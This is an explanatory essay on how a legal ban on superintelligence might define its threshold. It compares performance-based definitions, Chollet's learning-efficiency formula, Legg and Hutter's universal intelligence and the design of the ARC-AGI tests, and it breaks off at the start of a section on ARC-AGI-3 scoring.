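# Learning efficiency as a legal threshold for banning superintelligence

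## Why define superintelligence by how fast a system learns?

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence whose abilities go far beyond those of people across nearly all intellectual work. Several leading AI companies have said they mean to build it, and a growing number of scientists and public figures want governments to ban it. A ban needs a test, called the *prohibition threshold*, to separate forbidden systems from all others. Most proposals use a performance test, under which an AI counts as superintelligent if it does better than people at nearly everything. Other definitions are based on how little experience a system needs before it can do something new.

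The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signers want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that five Nobel laureates signed. By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures.

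The demand does not define superintelligence. A context note above it comes closest, describing companies' goal of building systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Other wordings soon circulated. In the institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which its website now dates to March 2026, Hardin (2026) wrote of outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) described the target as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI of roughly human breadth, and explained it as AI that does "many tasks" better than humans. These differences do little harm in a petition, but a statute would ban a different set of machines depending on which wording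 it used.

A performance threshold bans any system that outperforms at least a share *p* of people on at least a share *q* of the tasks on some list. In the Statement's context note, *p* is 100% and *q* is close to 100%. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, as Todd summarises it in *Do we already have AGI?*, mainly varies *p*: a "competent" AGI beats 50% of skilled people, an "expert" one 90%, and a superintelligent one all of them. Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and head of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that such comparisons have a natural baseline. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he argues that people differ too much at any given kind of work for there to be one "human level", and that an AI would be far above people in some abilities and well below them in others. A legislature can set *p* by decree, but would find *q* much harder to settle.

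### Uneven abilities and the wording of a ban

Researchers call it *jaggedness* when a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra is a current example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked the same model to count things in photographs. With three tries at each question, it got 27.5% of them right, the best result of the eight models tested. Three people, working separately, had each answered every question correctly.

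The gap is real, but that figure overstates it considerably, because Su and colleagues threw out questions that models had already mastered. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison, because its design rules required each puzzle to be easy for people but did not require it to defeat a model. It contains 125 spatial puzzles, such as getting a sofa around the corner of a corridor, which the player solves by clicking and dragging on a screen. People solved 94.1% of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%. On puzzles that unfold over time, people solved 94.7% and the model solved 52.0%.

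Some of these failures come from unreliability rather than inability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, tested models on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and four closely related prompts, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%. A statute that refers to "outperforming" people would have to specify whether it means accuracy on a single try or consistent accuracy across repeated runs and related prompts.

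Jaggedness extends beyond eyesight to research skills. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert attempts to reach the same score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. The contrast is only suggestive because the two results come from different models, but both tasks are part of a researcher's job, so one would expect a model that is good at one to be good at the other.

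If a law defines superintelligence by performance on "essentially all cognitive tasks", one lasting weakness may be enough to keep a system legal, whatever else it can do. For example, a model that miscounts objects in a photograph can still break into a well-defended network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network that security designers had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.

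A defender of the Statement's wording can reply that GPT-6 Astra is not a superintelligence and that other laws should deal with hacking tools. That seems right for GPT-6 Astra, but the wording could also exclude a later system that beats every human at hacking, persuasion and AI research and still loses to a child at some visual puzzle. Such a system could do its damage before anyone fixes the weakness. A developer might even leave the gap on purpose, since not training a model in one area is an easy way to stay outside the definition.

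A court could read "essentially" as forgiving small gaps, but it would then have to decide how big a gap is, and tasks do not come in natural units. Counting, for example, is one of 21 ability groups in the benchmark that Su and colleagues built, but it is also part of stocktaking, laboratory work, chart reading and many other jobs. GPT-6 Astra's overall score on the benchmark, 65.6%, depends heavily on the mix of questions. Two of the seven categories supply 70.9% of the items, and the model's results by category range from 31.7% to 83.4%, so a different mix would have given the same model a different overall score.

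A looser quantifier creates the opposite problem, because existing systems may already meet the definition. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and judged that Claude Fable 5.2, a commercial product, was "almost" there. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* holds that GPT-6 Astra already meets Forrester's own, looser definition. Hardin's "all humans at most cognitive tasks" would probably exclude both models for now, because it keeps *p* at 100%. "Many tasks better than humans" would cover both, and might also cover much older and simpler software, since computers have long beaten everyone at arithmetic.

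### A task list with a score

One way to discipline the quantifier is to fix the list of tasks in advance. The most developed attempt is that of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and they take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results. It has ten domains. Each contributes up to ten points, and a system with 100 points is an AGI. When they applied the scheme in 2025, they got these scores:

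| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These figures are out of date and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. The pattern of scores is still useful, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new information from recent experience.

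The total score hides that shape. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical system that scores 90 overall but zero on long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesiac, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights on similar grounds, doubting that a system that can't retain anything between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however many points it scores elsewhere.

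A law that bans any system whose domain scores add up to at least 90 would cover the amnesiac system, but also every other mix of strengths and weaknesses with the same total, dangerous or not. A law that requires a high score in every domain would exempt the amnesiac system, because its lowest score is zero. Changing the domains' weights would change which systems are banned, but the drafter would still have to choose between a total score and a minimum for each domain. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't treat their score as a measure of danger. They note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic, or to run a cyber campaign against a power grid, could arrive before or after AGI. Their glossary defines superintelligence separately, as an AI that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest", so a drafter using that definition would still have to decide how many domains count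 as "virtually all".

### Skill and learning

The empty row in the table, long-term memory storage, also differs in kind from most of the others. General knowledge and mathematics are abilities a system already has when it is tested, whereas long-term memory storage lets it add to its abilities. It counts for a tenth of the total score.

*Skill* is how well a system performs one task at a given moment, while *learning efficiency* is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. In a simplified example with 1,000 tasks, system A can already do 900 and needs 30 days of practice to learn each new one, while system B can do only 100 but learns a new one each day. After *t* days, A can do 900 + *t*/30 tasks and B can do 100 + *t*, so B catches up after about 828 days. By day 900, B can do all 1,000 tasks and A can do 930. A performance threshold at 90% of the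 tasks would ban A on the first day but allow B. The example assumes that every task takes equally long to learn and that learning one doesn't help with the next, neither of which is true of real systems. Still, anyone worried about what an AI might be able to do in three years has a reason to consider how fast it learns.

Learning efficiency is harder to measure in practice, as the sofa puzzles show. Ding and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions to puzzles of the same types, and its success rate rose from 1.6% to 33.1%. People took about 33 seconds per puzzle. A test of skill would count only the model's final 33.1%, while a measure of learning efficiency would divide its improvement by the 55,000 solutions used to train it. But people came to the puzzles with decades of experience moving furniture and looking round corners. Knowledge that bears on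 a task before the learner meets it is called a *prior*, and a fair comparison has to allow for it somehow. The training also improved the model on seven other benchmarks, so dividing its improvement on the puzzles alone by the number of solutions would understate what it had learned.

This approach comes mainly from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. Using this definition can change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 were already AGI, because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, against several families of definition. The claim was supported only under performance-based definitions, not under psychometric ones, which include the ten-domain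 score, or those based on skill acquisition. One author did all the scoring, and the evidence is now dated, but the definitions give different results because they measure different quantities. Some definitions combine performance and skill acquisition. Aguirre's "full" AGI, for example, must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at top expert level and be able to acquire new skills.

If a system can learn almost any skill quickly, its present gaps are temporary, and a regulator can act before they have all closed. Whether learning efficiency would work as a threshold for a ban depends on three questions. The first is whether it avoids the problem of jaggedness, since a system might learn some kinds of thing quickly and others hardly at all, and somebody would still have to choose the tasks. The second is whether it tracks danger. System A may learn slowly, but if its 900 skills include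 breaking into networks, it can do harm without learning anything more. The third is whether a law can use it. That would require a test that developers cannot rehearse for, and because the Statement's signers want to stop the *development* of superintelligence, the test would have to give a result before the system is finished.

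## How do these definitions work?

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a developer can reach almost any level of skill, either by building knowledge of a task into a system or by giving the system unlimited practice. One of his examples is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and within days players who were not champions had found reliable ways to win. The program also worked only in a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Its victories were not evidence that it would learn the other characters quickly.

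Chollet defined intelligence as learning efficiency over a chosen set of tasks, so that a system's performance is judged relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. He offered this definition as a guide for research and accepted that others could be valid in other contexts.

### From practice to skill

Suppose a system has to learn an unfamiliar board game. In Chollet's vocabulary, the game is a *task*, which produces situations (board positions), takes in responses (moves) and scores them. It also returns feedback, which may reveal all, part or none of the score. The system writes a *skill program*, which plays the game by turning each position into a move, and rewrites the program as feedback comes in. The *curriculum* is the full sequence of positions, moves and feedback during practice.

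When practice ends, the learner's last skill program plays new games without further help from the learner. The program's skill is its average score over all such games. Separating practice from testing is artificial, since a person keeps learning during an exam, but it lets Chollet measure what a learner has achieved at one moment.

Chollet treats a neural network's training algorithm as the intelligent system and the trained network as a skill program, so a released network would be a product of intelligence but not intelligent itself. This fits game-playing programs better than today's language models, which can pick up a new task from a few examples after training has ended. Such a model is itself a learner, and what it absorbed in training is part of its priors. A law using his definition would have to specify whether to measure the training process or the trained model.

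The examiner must also choose the *scope*, meaning the set of tasks that count, and set the level of skill at which each task counts as solved. The examiner then assigns each task a value, which Chollet acknowledges is subjective. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to tasks that don't. He defines a system's own scope to include only valued tasks that it can learn to the required level, so comparing two systems requires a shared scope.

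### Priors, experience and difficulty in one unit

Chollet needed a common unit to add knowledge and practice together. He took it from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A trillion zeros have a very short program, because a simple loop can print them, while a trillion random digits have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. The theory can also measure how much one object contributes to producing another, by counting how many bits the shortest program still needs when it is given the first object as input.

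Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before practice starts. The solution is the shortest skill program that reaches the required level. Only relevant knowledge counts, so storing many facts about medieval France adds almost nothing to a system's priors when it learns a board game.

Experience is the relevant information that practice supplies, summed over its steps and divided by the length of the solution. Each step counts for as much as it could still teach that particular learner. Chollet compares a fast learner, which absorbs everything it needs in ten steps, with a slow one that needs a hundred steps of the same curriculum. If both go through all hundred, every step adds to the slow learner's experience, but only the first ten add to the fast learner's.

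*Generalization difficulty* measures how far the final test differs from practice. It is how much of the test's solution is missing from the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in practice. If that program already passes the test, the difficulty is zero. Chollet gives an example with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", and it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right, because it kept information that seemed useless during practice.

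A developer may have foreseen the test, however, and built the answer into the system. Chollet therefore uses a *developer-aware* version of generalization difficulty, which also takes the system's initial state as given and counts only the part of the solution that is still missing. He describes generalization difficulty as the part of the solution that the practice program explains, but his formula measures the part it leaves unexplained, and only the formula fits the rest of his argument.

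### The formula, with numbers

Chollet gives one formula for reaching a set level of skill, which he calls the "sufficient case", and another for reaching the best level a system can manage. With simplified symbols, the sufficient case is:

I = average over tasks in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × G / (P + E) ]

θ is the required skill, ω the value of the task, G the developer-aware generalization difficulty, P the priors and E the experience. The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to the required skill, with each curriculum weighted by its probability Pr(C), so a system that succeeds only half the time gets about half the credit. In words, the score is skill times generalization, divided by priors plus experience, averaged over the scope. Leaving aside the effect of averaging, a single task is enough to show how the fraction works.

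Chollet gives no numerical example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the shortest program that plays the board game well enough is 1,000 bits long. A newcomer starts with 100 of those bits and a veteran of similar games starts with 700. The shortest strategy that would have played perfectly during practice supplies another 200 bits that neither had. Both systems are certain to reach the required skill, and skill and task value are both set at 1.

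| | Newcomer | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution known at the start | 100 | 700 |
| Priors (P) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Relevant bits received in practice | 1,100 | 300 |
| Experience (E) | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Bits missing after the initial state and the practice strategy | 700 | 100 |
| Generalization difficulty (G) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Score, G / (P + E) | 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.58 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.10 |

The newcomer scores almost six times as high as the veteran, even though the veteran needed much less practice and absorbed all of it the first time, while the newcomer had to receive 200 of its bits twice. Prior knowledge lowers the veteran's score in two ways. It raises P, which is in the denominator, and it lowers G, because less of the task is new to a system that already knows most of the answer. Without the developer-aware correction, G would be 0.8 for both systems, and the veteran would score higher,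 with 0.80 to the newcomer's 0.67.

In the extreme case, a system that starts with the whole solution has a G of zero and scores zero on that task, however well it plays. The formula measures learning rather than the strength of the resulting player, which is the same for both systems here. A ranking by fewest practice games would put the veteran first. "Learns quickly" and "has high learning efficiency" therefore mean different things once prior knowledge is taken into account, and a drafter who treats them as synonyms could end up with the opposite ranking.

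### Why nobody can calculate the score

P, E and G all depend on the length of a shortest program, and no general method can find it. Writing a program that produces the right output shows that the shortest one is no longer than that program. Showing that nothing shorter exists requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) cites a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that for any formal system, there is a length beyond which it cannot prove that a given object needs a program that long. The paper avoids this problem for its own measure by proving only how fast a quantity grows, which would not give a regulator a number to compare with a limit.

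Approximating the lengths does not solve the problem either. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) shows that no computable function stays within any fixed number of bits of the true length. Gurevich also found that generalization difficulty can depend heavily on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes any length by at most a constant, which the theory normally treats as harmless. But generalization difficulty is a ratio of lengths, and adding a constant to both can change the ratio greatly. Suppose G is 1/100 in one language, with lengths of 1 and 100 bits, and another language makes every shortest program a million bits longer. G is then 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or nearly 1, so a task that was rated easy is now rated about as hard as a task can be.

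That second language is contrived, and Gurevich accepts that people could agree on a single language with as little built-in knowledge as possible. A statute could impose one, but the shortest programs would still be impossible to find. Gurevich concludes that Chollet's approach doesn't really rest on the mathematics, which serves as inspiration. That seems right, and Chollet spoke of using a computable approximation of his formula.

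For practical comparisons, he recommended a much simpler method. Quantifying everything a system knows is generally impractical, so examiners should compare only systems with similar priors. They should choose tasks that all the systems can learn, set a skill level that all can reach, and see which system reaches it with the least experience. When priors and difficulty are roughly equal, the formula reduces to a count of experience, which in many tests means sample efficiency. The newcomer and the veteran could not be compared this way, because the veteran knows seven times as much of the solution.

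Any usable test is therefore a proxy. The best known is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game tests that began in Chollet's 2019 paper. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (2021) offers another, which replaces generalization difficulty with an estimate of how much a system's internal model has to change when the system encounters something new. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, asked Gurevich which real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Only evidence can answer that question for a proxy. One of Chollet's requirements for a good benchmark is that its makers establish how well success on it predicts success at real tasks.

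### A measure without people in it

Twelve years before Chollet's paper, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had used the same theory of shortest programs to build a measure that makes no reference to human beings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent in an environment. The agent acts, the environment sends back observations and rewards, and the total reward in any one environment cannot exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

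Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Intelligence tests treat 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that preferring simplicity is part of being intelligent. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge decisions across a wide range of environments but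 rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one rather complex environment among infinitely many. A crude agent that records which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it gains a little in almost every environment. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run and that makes the best possible choice given everything it has observed. People have no special place on the scale, and Legg and Hutter even wonder whether a human would score very highly compared with some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialized for processing input from human senses.

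Universal intelligence also differs from Chollet's definition in that it does not penalize an agent for using prior knowledge or computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They say the measure does reward an agent for learning quickly from data. But an agent that relied on a gigantic table of prepared answers would also count as highly intelligent if it did well enough across environments, and they "simply do not care" how it does so. Chollet uses a very similar machine to make the opposite point. Given unlimited data, a table that matches each new situation to the nearest one already seen could master any video game, but it would have almost no ability to generalize.

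Universal intelligence is no easier to calculate. Legg and Veness, who tried to build a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), describe the original measure as "only asymptotically computable". Legg and Hutter had already pointed to one way around this, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks people or machines to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The test grades each sequence by a computable measure of complexity that includes running time.

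They also did not mind that no test could fully capture their definition, and compared it to the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all. They argued that it is better to keep the ideal definition and go on improving the tests. That is good advice for a science, but a law that decides whether a company may build a machine has to name a test, or somebody with authority to choose one, and that test then becomes the definition in practice.

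Chollet rejects universal intelligence for a different reason. He thinks that intelligence is always limited to some scope of tasks, and that human intelligence is specialized too, though it feels general to us. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. People handle shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. In Chollet's view, researchers can at present meaningfully assess intelligence only on tasks that matter to people, so he considers a human frame of reference necessary as well as legitimate. He allows that engineers might build systems that generalize better than people, or over a broader scope.

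### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

A newer proposal, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, 2026), keeps Chollet's emphasis on learning but aims above the human level. It proposes replacing the goal of AGI with a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", which can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. The system is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. It need not have mastered every human task at once, so long as it could learn any of them.

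Much of their case rests on the *No Free Lunch* theorem, a result about learning and optimization by David Wolpert and William Macready. It holds that any two algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with all problems weighted equally. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If every four-digit sequence is equally likely, 0001 is as likely as 0000, so the rule "expect the same again" is right as often as "expect a change". A learner can beat chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and its assumptions match the more likely ones.

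Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no definition of intelligence should cover everything a computer could do. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. On these grounds they call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible. But Legg and Hutter had already answered the theorem in 2007. The theorem assumes that all environments have equal weight, while their measure gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones. The energy argument is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that an agent would divide its effort evenly and that learning one task would not help with the next. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, although it can do harm when the tasks compete.

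The theorem matters less to a ban on superintelligence than its prominence suggests, because it does not rule out a machine that learns everything people care about faster than people do, which is what the proposed definition requires. Human tasks are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to perform better in practice, and doubt that an AI built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match one built only for proteins. But they make an exception for a broad system that contains specialized parts, which a regulator would presumably treat as one system.

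They call Chollet inconsistent for writing about "general" intelligence while conceding that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. His formula works just as well without the word. They also reject his advice to measure progress against people, because systems that improve by playing against themselves can pass the human level without imitating anyone. Yet their own definition needs a human baseline, because showing that a system exceeds people requires knowing how well people do.

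Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected to the underlying claim that people are not general. They say it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with real limits on time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both positions can be true, because the objection assumes unlimited resources and the reply assumes limited ones. The reply is more relevant here because any definition based on efficiency has to work with limited resources.

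The proposal has two gaps that would matter to a drafter. First, it requires the system to learn tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues do not define, though they mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. Second, it sets no deadline, so a system that needed a century of training to overtake people at each new task would satisfy the wording, even though speed is supposed to be the measure.

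### Sutskever's 15-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the company Safe Superintelligence, described superintelligence in similar terms in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks the term AGI misled people. It arose as a contrast to "narrow" AI, such as chess programs, and encouraged the idea of a finished machine that can do everything. By that standard a human is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by continuing to learn. He imagines building "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows rather little and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. It would keep learning after release, through trial and error on the job. Sutskever agreed when Patel summed this up as a mind that "can learn to do every single job", rather than one that already knows how.

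A system like that could fail a performance threshold on the day of its release. The model of the 15-year-old also raises the question of how much of human learning speed comes from priors, which Sutskever discussed in the same interview. Teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, but they start with good eyesight and coordination, much of which may come from millions of years of evolution. He doubts that evolution can explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, since those skills are too recent, and he infers that people have some better method of learning in general. In Chollet's scheme, a fair test must allow for innate knowledge about objects or space, but innate strategies for learning are part of intelligence itself. If Sutskever is right, mathematics and programming would give a cleaner comparison between people and machines than driving does, at least for learners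 who start with no knowledge of either subject.

### What each definition counts

The four accounts differ in what they treat as the cost of learning and in what they want the learner to achieve.

| Definition | Resource spent | Goal | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Relevant prior knowledge plus relevant new information | A set level of skill at each valued task in a scope | They supply the scope and the baseline |
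| Universal intelligence | No direct charge, though slow learning loses reward | High reward in all computable environments, above all simple ones | None |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence | Time taken to learn a new task | Exceeding people at any human task, and learning useful tasks beyond them | They set the level to beat |
| Sutskever's fast learner | Trial and error on the job | Being able to learn every job | Their jobs supply the scope |

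None of these definitions includes a number at which superintelligence begins. With Chollet's measure, a legislature could ban systems whose learning efficiency is some multiple of a person's, but it would have to pick the multiple. With Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the legislature would have to add a time limit.

The choice between time and experience could also decide whether a system is legal. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years' worth of games in far less time, because computers can run many games at once. Patel raised with Sutskever the related possibility that copies of one model could learn different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned, which people cannot do. If a thousand copies each practised surgery for a month and pooled the results, the model would have learned surgery in one calendar month, faster than any human, but it would have used more than 83 years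 of practice. A statute that measured only sample efficiency might class it as a slow learner.

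## How do the ARC-AGI tests turn learning into a score?

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to follow Chollet's practical advice by comparing people and machines on tasks for which they have similar priors. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he started with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the series. Versions 1 and 2 are puzzles on colored grids. Version 3 is a set of small video games, and is the only version whose score depends on how much experience the player uses.

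### Learning a rule from a few examples

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of grids, each with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid, where a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In one task from the public training set, the first grid contains crooked green outlines on a black background. In the second, every black area that green cells completely surround has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in their outline have stayed black.

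Every solver gets the same few examples, so the score is the share of tasks solved after a small, fixed amount of experience. This measures sample efficiency only loosely, because a solver that finds the rule after one example gets the same credit as one that needs them all.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder, for instance by requiring several steps in sequence. People take about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 in the first version, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). More than 400 people without special training tried the tasks, to make sure humans could solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* questions how ordinary these people were, since ARC Prize appears to have described them elsewhere as "STEM Professionals".

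It turned out that models could practise for both versions. A computer can check a grid answer instantly, so a developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. After that, few puzzles in the real test are unfamiliar to the model. ARC Prize believes that this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as a table of numbers, with no mention of ARC-AGI or of which number stood for which color, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. The model had evidently seen ARC-AGI material in training, though this doesn't show how much it had practised. This practice adds to a model's priors, and the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't correct for that.

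### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, has 135 handmade games, which ARC Prize also calls environments. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and chooses one action. Depending on the game, the choices include up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The player is told only that this is a game, that the goal is to win, and which actions are available, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. In the public game ls20, for example, the player has to change a symbol in various ways until it matches an object, then bring it across a map to that object. A newcomer can find this out only by moving around and watching what happens.

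Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has already learned with new complications. A player who understood the first level should therefore need to explore less in the second.

To keep priors similar, ARC Prize allows the games to draw only on *core knowledge*, a term from developmental psychology for the basic understanding of the world that people have from early childhood. It covers four areas:

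- objects that persist, move and collide
- simple geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside
- intuitive physics, such as gravity and bouncing
- the recognition that some things act with a purpose

The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green never means "go". These rules limit the knowledge a game requires, but players can still use what they already know. Many adults have years of experience with video games, and language models have been trained on text about thousands of them. That knowledge can also mislead. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

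The games also have to differ from one another. ARC Prize checked whether one program could solve two games with at most half the combined length of separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. The check borrows from the theory behind Chollet's formula, but it needs only programs that somebody has written.

Another rule limits wins by luck. In a trial with a handful of games, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) found that little more than random search could beat some of them. For the full test, ARC Prize decided that random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It allows more lucky wins in tutorials, and random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 attempts.

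The public can play only 25 of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers under agreements not to keep the data. The last 55 are for a prize competition, and very few people have access to them. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games also use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

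It is unclear whether the public or the non-public games are harder. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, for people as well as AI, but ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has released human replays only for the public games, so the replays can't show which are harder.

### Who the humans are

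ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. About ten people got one attempt each at every candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidates.

ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. This means that at least two people solved each game, but a typical member of the public would score well below 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts on each of the 25 public games, and 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

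The pay may have affected the results too. Participants received $115 to $140 for a session and $5 for every game they finished. They got nothing extra for using few actions, so they had reason to click quickly and see what happened. People trying to save actions could probably have used fewer, which would make the human baseline more lenient than it looks.

### From actions to a percentage

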